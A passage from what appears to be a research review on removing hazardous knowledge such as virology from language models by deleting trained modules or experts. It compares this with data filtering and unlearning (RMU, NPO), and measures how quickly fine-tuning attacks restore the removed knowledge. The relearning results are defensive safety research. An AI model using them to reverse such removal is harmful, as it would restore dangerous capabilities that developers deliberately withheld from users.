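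They then gave a language model the 20 passages on which an expert had its strongest effect and asked it to describe the expert's role in one sentence. A second language model used the description to distinguish new passages that strongly activated the expert from passages that activated other experts. The second model did this well for most of the hundreds of experts tested. One expert closed brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, another completed chemical suffixes, and another responded to the names of Iranian provinces and districts. A few had roles closer to a subject, such as patents and legal citations. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are "fine-grained task experts", rather than broad subject specialists or simple detectors of particular tokens.

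Their other evidence is a score that compares the words an expert promotes with the average for its layer. In late layers, experts looked far more specialised when the researchers sorted the vocabulary into 5,000 small groups than when they used 10 large ones. But some of that difference is arithmetic, because merging groups can only reduce such a score. The researchers also based their descriptions on each expert's strongest responses. OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts per token, so an average expert handles about an eighth of all text, and a label such as "patents" may not describe most of what it does.

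Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside the experts. For a set of texts on one subject, they gave each neuron the score

I = ‖w‖ √(Σ (p a)²)

where a is the neuron's activity on a token, p is the weight that the router gives its expert, w is the neuron's outgoing weights, and the sum runs over all tokens. A neuron scores highly if it is often active, belongs to an expert with a large weight and has a large effect on the residual stream. They calculated the scores in six models for texts on mathematics, medicine and code, Chinese text and general chat, and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer.

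Two samples from the same category shared between 58% and 74% of these neurons, while samples from different categories shared between 15% and 24%. Random selection would give about 6%. So the models have neurons for particular subjects, but different subjects also share many neurons. On average, only 28% to 40% of a category's top neurons were exclusive to it. This figure somewhat overstates the mixing, because most subjects appeared twice, once as ordinary text and once as multiple-choice questions, and a neuron important for both versions did not count as exclusive.

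Each category's exclusive neurons were concentrated in a minority of experts. Between 13% and 23% of experts had significantly more of these neurons than chance would predict, and together those experts held 66% to 83% of the category's total. The router also sent the category's text to these experts more often than it sent other text, by 4 to 26 percentage points. But the same experts also contained neurons for other categories. Deleting all of these experts would remove roughly a sixth of the model's experts, damage performance on other subjects and still leave 17% to 34% of the target category's exclusive neurons.

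These findings are mostly compatible. A closing bracket in LaTeX probably produces a similar hidden state wherever it occurs, so a router that follows the geometry of hidden states would send most such brackets to the same experts, and one of those could become the bracket expert that Herbst and colleagues describe. Medical texts also share some hidden states, which would explain why some experts hold more medical neurons than others. On the older dispute, Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that individual neurons can specialize in a subject even when no expert as a whole does.

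Researchers disagree about how well people can interpret an expert's role. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think it is at least as hard as understanding hidden states in general, which researchers have not managed even for dense models. Herbst and colleagues think a one-sentence description of each expert is already useful. Such descriptions may well predict where an expert is most active but not which experts a long chain of reasoning will use. Either view is discouraging for a developer who wants to delete a model's knowledge of virology, because neither an expert that handles brackets nor one that nobody can interpret is a virology module.

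### Switching off the experts behind a fact

An expert can be active on a question without the model needing it to answer. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, tested whether models need particular experts by switching them off. They asked two models the same factual questions in up to 42 languages and looked for experts that were more active in the languages where the model answered correctly than in those where it failed. They excluded experts that were active on many questions. For each question they tested this way, they disabled about 20 of the model's roughly 6,000 experts and asked it again. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

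| Experts disabled | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those identified for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those identified for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The identified experts matter for the particular fact, since disabling another question's experts did little more harm than disabling random ones. But disabling a question's own experts left more than half of the correct answers intact, and Bandarkar and colleagues think the model can often retrieve the same fact by other routes. They also tested only facts that a model knew in some languages but not others. Facts it knew in nearly every language were harder to remove.

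Most of the experts identified for a question were unique to that question, and they were spread across the layers. A subject such as virology contains thousands of facts. If each fact depends on a different handful of scattered experts, the whole subject could easily depend on most of the model. Localising single facts is therefore encouraging for research on how models remember, but it does not bring developers much closer to being able to remove a subject.

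OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, published in 2025, divide the network more finely than experts do. Training forces nearly all the weights to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the right quotation mark, the researchers pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were much smaller than the ones in ordinary models, and people could follow some of them step by step. But small circuits can still share parts. Closing a string and closing a bracket might both rely on a neuron that detects an opening symbol. Researchers couldn't tell this from the size of each circuit and would have to compare the circuits, or delete one and test the other task.

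### Groups of experts that work alone

The evidence so far concerns models whose routers could choose any expert for any token. EMO's training rule imposes some structure by restricting all the tokens in a document to one pool of experts. To choose the pool, the training procedure averages the weight the router gives each expert over the document's tokens and takes the d experts with the highest averages. The resulting groups tend to follow subjects because tokens in one document usually concern the same subject.

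Load balancing conflicted with this restriction when it was calculated over only a few documents at a time. It pushed each document's tokens towards many experts while the pool limited them to a few, which made training unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated the balance over a larger and more varied set of documents spread across many processors, so that different documents could use different experts while the overall load stayed even. They also drew the pool size d at random for each document, between 8 and 127, because a model trained with one fixed pool size worked badly with groups of any other size.

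The researchers trained EMO and a standard MoE with the same architecture on the same 1 trillion tokens. With all experts available, EMO was slightly worse than the standard MoE on four of five sets of tests and slightly better on MMLU, where it scored 42.8% against 42.4%. The researchers then chose experts for one subject at a time, such as physics or history. They ranked experts by the weight that the router gave them on a few example questions, kept the highest-ranked ones in each layer and deleted the rest.

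Keeping only 25% of the experts lowered EMO's average score by about 1 percentage point, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 3. The same reductions lowered the standard MoE's score by about 10 and 15 points. Guessing on MMLU gives about 25%, so a 15-point drop from 42% would leave a score only about 2 points above chance. A more elaborate way of choosing the experts did not fix the standard model's poor performance with small groups, so the problem was probably the model and not the selection method. Among models trained on less data, EMO's group of 32 experts did at least as well as a 32-expert model trained from scratch.

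Grouping tokens by the experts they used produced groups such as prepositions and definite articles in the standard MoE, and groups such as health, news reporting and US politics in EMO. Across 24 subject areas on the web, most pairs of subjects used similar experts in the standard model (similarity above 0.6) but much less similar ones in EMO (below 0.4), especially in the later layers. In the early layers, neither model separated subjects much.

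These results show that a small group of experts can be enough for a subject, but not that the deleted experts lacked knowledge of it. If 32 experts are enough for mathematics, the other 96 might still hold a fair amount of mathematical knowledge, and deleting them wouldn't reveal it. Similarly, putting REX's hazardous-knowledge experts back was enough to restore the model's score, although much of the knowledge had also been available elsewhere.

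The training rule gives some reason to expect such overlap in EMO. With d anywhere between 8 and 127, the average pool contains more than half of the experts, so many documents about medicine could use most of each layer. The shared expert and the attention layers also learn from every document. Weaker evidence against overlap is that randomly chosen groups of experts soon did no better than guessing as they got smaller, so the experts outside a subject's group can't simply replace those in it. But random deletion also separates experts that have learned to work together, so a failed test could mean either that the knowledge is missing or only that the model can no longer use it.

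The direct test would be to delete the experts for one subject, keep all the others and compare the result with a model trained without that subject. Wang and colleagues propose switching off the groups of experts for gambling or adult content in children's products and restricting access to the biomedical groups, but they leave this to future work. How well this would work depends on the outcome of that test. If other experts, the shared expert or attention had learned enough biology, an attacker could still misuse the model with the biomedical group switched off, though less conveniently.

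### Experts assigned to a domain in advance

Developers can avoid searching for the right group by deciding beforehand which data each expert learns from. DEMix does this with document labels. FlexOlmo (2025) trains experts separately on different owners' datasets, then merges them into one MoE model. The parts that all experts share stay frozen while each owner trains an expert, so what the model learned from a private dataset is only in that owner's expert, and deleting the expert removes it.

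Wang and colleagues object that fixed domains need labels for the whole training set, that the categories are often ambiguous, and that a model built around them adapts poorly to subjects nobody planned for. They also argue such restrictions limit how good the full model can be. DEMix failed Cloud and colleagues' test on tree stories whenever some labels were missing. EMO needs no labels, but its developers can't reserve a group for virology in advance. If virology ends up in the same group as ordinary medicine, they can't remove one without the other.

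FlexOlmo's guarantee covers data, so it is more precise than anything EMO offers but narrower than a guarantee that a function is removed. If the shared parts already learned from public training data how viruses spread, deleting a laboratory's expert removes only what that laboratory's documents added. The guarantee also depends on keeping the shared parts frozen, because later training of the whole merged model on the laboratory's documents could add the same knowledge to the shared parts.

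## How quickly does fine-tuning restore a function after its module is deleted?

In the three systems whose developers have tested this, fine-tuning restores a deleted function about as slowly as it teaches the function to a model trained with the relevant data filtered out. Functions that developers suppress after training come back much faster. The tests used fairly small models and measured text prediction, so they are weaker evidence about dangerous skills than about knowledge in general.

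### What the speed of recovery reveals

A network can fail at a task because it lacks the knowledge, or because something stops it from using knowledge it has. The two failures can look the same from outside, but they respond differently to fine-tuning. Suppose a network predicts uvx from an input x, where v stands for an early layer that detects some feature and u for a later layer that turns the feature into an answer. The right answer is x. With the loss set to half the squared error and x² averaging 1, the gradients are

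∂L/∂u = v(uv − 1)

∂L/∂v = u(uv − 1)

A network that never learned the task might have u = v = 0.1, so its output is 0.01x. A network that learned the task and then lost only the last step has v = 1 and u = 0, so its output is zero, which is slightly worse. But the second network's gradient on u is about ten times larger, and with the same small steps it regains half of the function in about a quarter of the time.

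A similar gap appears in language models. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained one model on all the data and another, the "oracle", without the target data. It then trained two networks to copy the oracle's outputs, one starting from the first model's weights and the other from random weights. Both learned to behave like the oracle. The copy that started from random weights relearned the target data about as quickly as the oracle did, but the copy that started from the first model's weights relearned it faster. Comparing an ablated model's loss with a data-filtered model's therefore doesn't show what remains in the ablated model's weights, but a relearning test gives some evidence.

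The baseline for such a test is again the data-filtered model, not zero recovery. The filtered model has already learned the language, the style of scientific writing and whatever biology it picked up from general text, so fine-tuning has to supply only the rest. If an ablated core recovers faster than the filtered model learns, it probably kept something the filtered model never had.

### Biology after SGTM

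Shilov and colleagues ran the test on their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models. They deleted the biology module, fine-tuned the remaining network on a mixture of biology and other text, and counted how many biology tokens it needed to match an ordinary model's loss on biology. They fine-tuned and measured the two filtered models in the same way. For comparison, they also applied RMU, the unlearning method from REX's clean-up step, to an ordinary model.

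| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter (no biology articles) | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter (also no medicine, chemistry or earth science) | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM with the module deleted | 350 | 92 million |

The Wikipedia dataset contains about 137 million tokens of biology. The SGTM model needed two thirds of that amount, which suggests that it was relearning most of the subject. The RMU model needed about a tenth. RMU had changed only the MLP weights in three of the sixteen layers, so the other layers and all the attention heads still held whatever biology they had learned.

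The weak filter is the fairest comparison for SGTM because both models trained on the articles about medicine and chemistry. Their results differ by only 25 steps, so calling them equal is safer than saying that SGTM did better.

However, the SGTM model was also somewhat worse at general subjects than the filtered models, and a weaker network might learn anything more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, whose loss on general knowledge was slightly higher than SGTM's. They used step 8,500 of about 9,700 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one. SGTM recovered in about as many steps as the weakly filtered model, and for roughly the first 100 steps its biology loss stayed above the strictly filtered model's. General weakness therefore doesn't seem to explain the slow recovery.

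In the same comparison, most of SGTM's recovery was slow, but its loss on biology at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's. The two curves then met. Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM may have removed some of the biology only superficially. In terms of the example with u and v, deleting the module may have cut off the last step of some computations and left the earlier steps in the core. Part of the early drop could also be repair of the rest of the network, which deleting neurons can disturb.

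### GRAM and a small sample of text

Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each ablated model on a small, fixed sample of text from every topic it was supposed to lack, then recalculated its compute ratio to measure how much of the function had returned. An ordinary model has a compute ratio of 1. The table gives the results for the small models trained on children's stories, where the sample was 128 sequences per topic.

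| Method | General stories | Removed topics before fine-tuning | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM and data filtering each gained about 0.09. MaxEnt returned almost to the level of an ordinary model. DEMix had by far the lowest score after fine-tuning, but only because it did badly on everything, including the general stories. Resistance to relearning is hard to interpret without a measure of general ability. The same problem affects FT-LoRA's low scores, though less severely.

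GRAM can also be used to check the relearning test itself, because its developers can control leakage by choosing how much labelled target data updates the core. After fine-tuning, the score on removed topics was 0.78 when none of this data updated the core and 0.97 when all of it did. The relearning test therefore detects leakage of this size. However, the scores differed by about as much after ablation alone, so fine-tuning added little in this case.

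Results were similar for the models with 800 million parameters. GRAM stayed close to data filtering, while fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt. The fine-tuning sample for these models, about half a million tokens, was 1.3% of the text on each subject in the training data.

Roland and colleagues used the same half-million-token sample for every model, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to the filtered models at every size, and all the methods became more resistant as the models grew. Much of this trend may come from the design of the test. The sample is more than a fifth of the text on each subject that an ordinary model trains on at the smallest size, but about 0.2% at the largest. Roland and colleagues note this difference, which means the larger models faced a relatively weaker attack. It doesn't affect the comparison between GRAM and filtering at each size.

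### The Harry Potter books

Relearning is a more demanding test for NULLs, because gradients from the Harry Potter books could update the shared neurons throughout training. Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on web text and the seven books. They then switched off the books' neurons, fine-tuned the model on part of the books and tracked its loss on another part.

When the model was fine-tuned after its module was deleted, the loss fell along nearly the same curve as in a model trained without the books. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which fine-tunes a finished model to give the target text a lower probability, was also used to try to remove the books from an ordinary model. Further fine-tuning reversed the effect of NPO within 10 steps.

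Agreement along the whole curve is better evidence than a single score, since two models can have the same score at one point and differ elsewhere. It is also what one would expect if interference from other text had removed the books' details from the shared neurons. But names and plots that appear in only one source are the easiest case for this mechanism.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested a model with the books' neurons switched off but not deleted. Someone who publishes the weights would have to delete those neurons, because others could otherwise switch them back on. In NULLs, each of these neurons is also used for other sources, so deleting them could remove some other knowledge too.

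### How large is the advantage over unlearning?

SGTM's sevenfold advantage over RMU depends on the experiment. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared RMU with several kinds of filtering in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as the target. At the largest size, a model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as an ordinary model with RMU, and a model trained with only the medical words and phrases blanked out needed 13 times as many. Before fine-tuning, however, the RMU model had a much higher loss on medical text than any of the filtered models, so ranking the methods by that loss alone would have wrongly put RMU first.

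Unlearning can also be made more resistant to relearning than it is with RMU, MaxEnt or NPO. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an addition to RMU that targets minor components of a model's internal representations. Models unlearned with this addition regained less accuracy on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity than models unlearned with RMU alone. The SGTM, GRAM and NULLs experiments did not include this method, so the advantage of a module over the best unlearning could be smaller than they suggest.

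### More resistant than a filtered model

Equalling a data-filtered model is not the limit. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on educational web text after removing the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. They then used some of the removed documents to push the model away from medicine. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step of gradient ascent, which in simplified form is

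θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text)

The plus sign means the step raises the loss on medical text, and c sets the step's strength. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then had to be trained on to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering of single tokens | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
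| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, fine-tuning needed 20 times as many tokens to restore the medical knowledge when suppression was added to filtering as it did with filtering alone. The side effects were limited. Compared with the unfiltered model, loss was 0.01 higher on general web text and 0.59 higher on questions about biology, the subject closest to medicine. Filtering alone raised the biology loss by 0.44. RMU does better here than in the other experiments because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model already trained on filtered data, which had less medical knowledge for fine-tuning to uncover.

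The absolute token counts are small. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, and the filtered model needed only 100,000. That figure isn't comparable to the 85 million tokens the weakly filtered model needed in the SGTM experiment, because the subjects, training data and fine-tuning all differ. The reference loss in the medical experiment may also be easy to reach, because it comes from a model trained on web pages, and a model can approach it partly by learning the style of medical papers.

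Glarou and Jaggi's tests with medical questions support this suspicion. They continued fine-tuning their two largest models well after the loss on papers had recovered. The suppressed models were still worse at the questions than the filtered ones, so some resistance remained. But by then they were no worse than the models trained with single-token filtering, which had needed far fewer tokens to recover on the papers. The factor of 20 applies to predicting medical papers, and the gain in resistance for medical ability could be considerably smaller.

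Another of Glarou and Jaggi's experiments shows that the loss before fine-tuning can be a poor predictor of how quickly a model recovers. Optimisers keep running records of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate records for ordinary training and for suppression. When they used shared records for both in a model with 113 million parameters, suppression raised the loss on medical papers by 10.99 instead of 0.47. Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the model needed about as many tokens to recover as it did with separate records. Sharing the records also made the model far worse at predicting biology text.

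A developer might combine suppression with a module by pushing the core away from the target data while the module learns from that data. Cloud and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they gave the original neurons a negative learning rate for the word "tree". Suppression could also damage features in the core that the module needs. Glarou and Jaggi did not test their method on a modular network or compare it with SGTM.

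Their results also complicate relearning tests. If training can make a subject harder to learn than it is for a model that has never seen it, slow recovery does not prove that no knowledge remains. A core could hold traces of virology that speed up relearning and also have damage that slows it, and the two effects could cancel out. Shilov and colleagues' comparison with weaker filtered models partly addresses this, but it matched the models only on general knowledge, so it could not exclude damage specific to the features needed for biology.

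### Larger budgets and real capabilities

A test with a fixed fine-tuning budget measures recovery at only one point in training. Two models might look equally resistant after half a million tokens, because neither has had time to learn much, but differ after 50 million. The SGTM experiment is more informative because it continued until the models had fully recovered, though it tested only one model size.

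More fine-tuning does overcome filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning restored almost everything that filtering had removed from these models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Larger models took more resources to restore, but even the largest took a modest amount. The paper also cites a filtered language model with 6.9 billion parameters that needed up to about 300 million tokens to recover, nearly 600 times GRAM's sample. If deleting a module works only as well as filtering, a developer who publishes the core should expect a determined attacker with suitable data to restore the function.

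It is unclear how model size affects the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore a function. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining data to recover, but Rathi and Radford found that larger text models needed a smaller share. A company therefore can't use the existing tests to calculate how strongly a much larger modular model would resist this fine-tuning.

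The relearning tests on SGTM, GRAM and NULLs measured loss on biology articles, scientific papers and novels, not whether a model regained a dangerous skill. In a model large enough to be tested on benchmarks of such skills, the ability to answer questions or plan an experiment might return earlier or later than the ability to predict text. The medical results suggest that the difference can be large.

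### A deleted module and a module in use

All of these tests delete the module before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data then produce a large error that only the core can reduce, so the core learns quickly. If a company leaves the module attached and continues training, the module, rather than the core, reduces much of that error. But that training can last much longer than the fine-tuning in these tests, and it can reward the function directly.

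The earlier example with a core parameter a and a module parameter b shows why passing the relearning test doesn't predict whether the boundary will survive further training. Suppose the mask has worked perfectly, so that a = 0 and b = 1. If the developer deletes b, the core is identical to a data-filtered model, so it relearns at the same speed and passes the test. If the developer keeps b and trains the whole network without the mask, weight decay slowly moves the function into the core until the core holds half of it.

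## Does the boundary hold when the module stays in place during later training?

The GRAM and NULLs experiments ended with pretraining, so they did not test this. Indirect evidence suggests that a module will usually keep its function through later fine-tuning. There is much less evidence on whether the core will also pick up that function, which would break the boundary.

Roland and colleagues leave the question open for both GRAM and FT-LoRA. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that post-training could include a regulariser, an extra loss term to keep each source's knowledge where it is, but they have not designed one. A full test of containment would compare the ablated model with a data-filtered one after the same post-training, but none of the studies below does this.

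### Groups of experts after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues cut EMO down to the experts for one subject, then fine-tuned what was left. They also annealed a standard MoE (trained it for a final stretch with a falling learning rate) under EMO's rule, which restricts each document to one pool of experts. The table gives MMLU scores.

| Experts kept per layer | EMO | EMO, fine-tuned | Annealed MoE | Annealed MoE, fine-tuned |
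|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8% | 43.6% | 42.3% | 43.7% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 41.7% | 38.8% | 39.9% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 40.1% | 35.4% | 37.3% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 37.3% | 32.1% | 33.5% |

Cutting EMO to 32 experts lowered its score by 1.4 points without fine-tuning and 1.9 points with it. A standard MoE still degraded sharply after fine-tuning. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, 16 fine-tuned EMO experts scored 28.3%, slightly more than the fine-tuned full model's 27.8%.

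Fine-tuning therefore did not make EMO's groups less usable. But the other experts had been removed before fine-tuning began, so no function could move into them. The result shows that a group can keep learning on its own, which is useful for deploying small models, but it does not test whether functions stay within a group when the other experts are present.

In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a group of 32 experts separately, then put them back into the original model in place of the old versions. The combined model did better than the original but worse than the 32 experts alone, possibly because its router can still send tokens to experts that weren't fine-tuned. A developer who wants to keep a boundary might accept this shortfall, because the other 96 experts can't learn from data they never process.

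This kind of structure can appear quickly. The annealed model trained on 1 trillion tokens as a standard MoE and then on only 50 billion under EMO's rule, yet it lost 3.5 points when cut to 32 experts, compared with about 10 for a standard MoE. EMO's own groups were better at most sizes, so applying the rule from the start helps.

If a final stage with 5% as much data can create much of the structure, a similar amount of training without the rule might undo much of it. The comparison does not include a model trained as EMO and then annealed as a standard MoE. That case would be closer to a company dropping the mask for post-training.

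### What post-training changes in ordinary experts

Ordinary MoE models have no enforced boundary, but comparing their organisation before and after post-training gives some idea of how much later training rearranges a network. Zhou and colleagues used their neuron scores to rank the neurons in each layer for a given subject, then calculated the correlation between the rankings at successive checkpoints. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same.

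Most of the change after pretraining came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The median correlation across this step was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another open model. In later stages, such as training on people's preferences between answers, it stayed above 0.997. Pretraining brought far more change, with a correlation of only 0.34 between OLMoE's first and last pretraining checkpoints.

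These numbers are evidence for persistence, but they describe the bulk of the neurons. A layer of OLMoE has tens of thousands of neurons, and a few hundred could learn virology without changing the correlation much. A neuron can also keep its rank while what it contributes changes. Finally, the subjects were far broader than virology.

Looking only at which experts are active would reveal even less. Zhou and colleagues found many periods during pretraining when the router's choices hardly changed but the important neurons inside the experts did.

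Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, found a much larger effect. They trained two MoE models further on text that was about 60% Hebrew and 40% English. To measure whether an expert preferred one language, they gave it the score

(h − e) / (h + e)

where h and e are the average weights that the router gives the expert on Hebrew and English text. An expert counted as shared if its score was between −0.1 and 0.1. With weights of 0.012 and 0.010, for example, the score is 0.09 and the expert is just within the shared range.

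| Model | Further training | Shared experts before | Shared experts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Continued pretraining | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Supervised fine-tuning | 73.4% | 96.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Continued pretraining | 73.4% | 99.2% |

Hebrew tokens also spread more evenly over the experts in both models. The experts had become specialized in one language during pretraining, though no rule required it, and training on both languages removed much of that specialization.

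This looks a lot like re-entanglement, but the measure has weaknesses. Bar Joseph and colleagues averaged each expert's score over all layers, even though expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next. This averaging pulls scores towards zero, so the shares of shared experts are probably too high both before and after. The score also describes the router's choices, not what each expert has learned.

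When Bar Joseph and colleagues switched off the load-balancing loss, routing stayed closer to the pretrained pattern and the model adapted less well to the new data. A developer could switch off this loss during fine-tuning to preserve how work is divided among experts, though the model would learn less.

The training data may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Instruction data usually cover many subjects lightly, whereas the Hebrew-enriched text exercised the function whose experts the researchers were measuring. A company that post-trains a model for general conversation might therefore see little change around its virology module, but it should expect more if it turns the model into a biology assistant.

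### Reasons for a module to keep its function

Fine-tuning tends to leave the main structure of a network's weights intact. Singular value decomposition breaks a weight matrix into separate directions:

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The layer maps an input along vᵢ to an output along uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. In *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these directions before and after fine-tuning in language and image models. The strongest directions barely rotated, while weaker ones and those in deeper layers changed more.

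They also put the pretrained directions back into fine-tuned versions of BERT, a small language model, while keeping the fine-tuned strengths. Performance on two sentence-comparison tasks barely changed, but it fell a lot when they used random directions instead.

This stability came mainly from the updates being small compared with the existing weights. Some large updates still left the strongest directions in place because they ran along those directions instead of across them. Models with more pretraining data were also more stable.

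Each GRAM module has its own weight matrices, so its strongest directions would probably survive ordinary fine-tuning. The core's strongest directions presumably serve many tasks at once. Even if they all survive, the core could still learn its own copy of a narrow function such as virology in its weaker directions, which are less stable.

Features that the new data do not use also tend to survive. The gradient on a weight is proportional to the activity of the feature it reads, so weights that read a feature inactive on the new data change only through weight decay. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for a two-layer linear network in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They also trained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages. In one set of runs with the smaller model, the stages used general web text, text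 about music and text about chemistry.

Putting some of the music text into pretraining barely changed the model's loss on music at the end of the second stage, but the model had forgotten less about music after the chemistry stage. This was true even when the total amount of music text was the same, so the timing also mattered. GRAM's modules learn from the start of pretraining, so their functions may last better than those of a module added to a finished model.

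The same theory suggests why the core might not learn virology in later training. In Feng and colleagues' two-layer network, the gradient on each layer contains the other layer's weight as a factor, so later training cannot strengthen a feature whose strength is exactly zero, even if that feature would help fit the new data. A core that never formed any features specific to virology would likewise learn them slowly at first.

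Real networks begin with random weights, not zeros, so this can only delay learning. GRAM's core also trains on about half of the virology batches, so it already has some of the features. Feng and colleagues measured how much of a capability survived in the whole model but did not test which parameters held it.

### How training on one thing changes another

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. One example comes from Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, who cite a model that learned archaic names for birds and then answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in the nineteenth century. They call such effects spillover and measure them as

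S = ½ · average of (f_new(x) − f_old(x))²

where f_old and f_new are the model's outputs before and after fine-tuning, and the average runs over inputs x that the developers did not mean to affect.

Fine-tuning on one input can change the output for others, as in a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the model is fine-tuned only on the input (1, 1) to raise its output by 1, gradient descent adds 0.5 to each weight. This raises the output for (1, 0) by 0.5 but leaves the output for (1, −1) the same, because the two changes cancel. Spillover depends on whether the output for an input is sensitive to the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights.

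Awasthi and colleagues prove that, for nonlinear models under certain conditions, spillover is at least proportional to

γ² × (average squared change in output on the fine-tuning examples)

γ measures overlap. Fine-tuning can move the parameters in several directions, and γ is determined by the one that least affects the outputs on other inputs. If even that direction changes those outputs, some spillover is unavoidable. Keeping the parameters close to their starting values does not necessarily help, since the outputs on the fine-tuning examples still have to change. This is compatible with the stability that Yu and colleagues found, because a small change in the weights can noticeably change behaviour.

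The theorem applies to fine-tuning on a few examples with squared error, and its bound weakens as the number of examples grows. The experiments used linear and simple nonlinear models. These results are therefore better evidence about why spillover happens than about how much to expect from a company's post-training.

For a core that handles general biology, the overlap with virology is presumably large. Training it on biology questions could change its answers about viruses, even if none of the questions mention them. But the theorem gives only the size of the change. The core might get better at virology, get worse, or just answer in a different style, so spillover alone doesn't mean the boundary has failed.

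### Options for continuing the training

Spillover into the core is possible only if the core, or something always attached to it, can change. Developers have several ways to control what can change.

| What later training may change | What this guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only the modules | With the modules off, the model is exactly as before | The core cannot learn to follow instructions |
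| Core or module, depending on each example's label | With a fully closed mask, labelled target data do not update the core | Post-training data need labels |
| Only new adapters | The old core and modules stay the same, and deleting an adapter undoes its training | Adapters have limited capacity, and one that is always on can learn the target function |
| Everything | Nothing about the boundary | Developers have to test the boundary again |

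Freezing gives the strongest guarantee, since training cannot change frozen parameters. It can also protect abilities outside the new data. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes a case in which full fine-tuning on mathematics changed a model's input and output layers and damaged its "thinking mode". LoRA left those layers unchanged, and the ability survived.

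In a modular model, however, post-training usually aims to change general behaviour. If only the modules can learn, they have to learn to follow instructions, and deleting the virology module would remove part of that ability. A new adapter for instructions avoids this problem, but it has to be on for every user, so in effect it extends the core. If the instruction data contain virology, the adapter may learn some of it and keep it after the developer deletes the virology module, so the developer needs to sort the data as carefully as the parameters.

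An experiment in *WeAct* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) supports this. It divided research tasks into three stages: planning, searching and writing. The researchers froze Qwen3-32B and trained adapters for it on one stage after another, in all six possible orders. One version used a single shared adapter for all three stages. Another used a separate adapter for each stage. A third also used three adapters, but assigned each sequence of research steps to one of them at random.

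The shared adapter had as many parameters as the three separate ones together, but its token-prediction accuracy fell by an average of 1.67 percentage points as it learned other stages. In writing, it lost about half of what it had gained. When data was assigned at random to three adapters, accuracy still fell by 1.12 points, so separating the parameters without sorting the data prevented only about a third of the forgetting. The single-stage adapters lost nothing, which was guaranteed because later stages did not train them.

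These figures come from one run and measure forgetting. A boundary fails when the core learns something it should not, which this run could not test because WeAct's core could not learn at all. Still, avoiding either problem depends on sending each kind of data to the right parameters.

With separate adapters and the best way of switching between them, the agent averaged 45.5% on eight research benchmarks, compared with 42.8% for full fine-tuning. Training the adapters took about twice the compute of a single adapter with the same total number of parameters, but less than full fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues could add an adapter for code and retrain the one for writing without changing the others. Merging the adapters into one fixed set of weights worked badly, so the agent had to load them one at a time.

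Roland and colleagues acknowledge that abilities such as reasoning are useful in several stages and hard to assign to one adapter. General biology presents the same problem for a virology module. Adapters may also be too small for long training. Roland and colleagues warn that their tests suited FT-LoRA, because the tests used little data on each restricted subject and only one pass through it.

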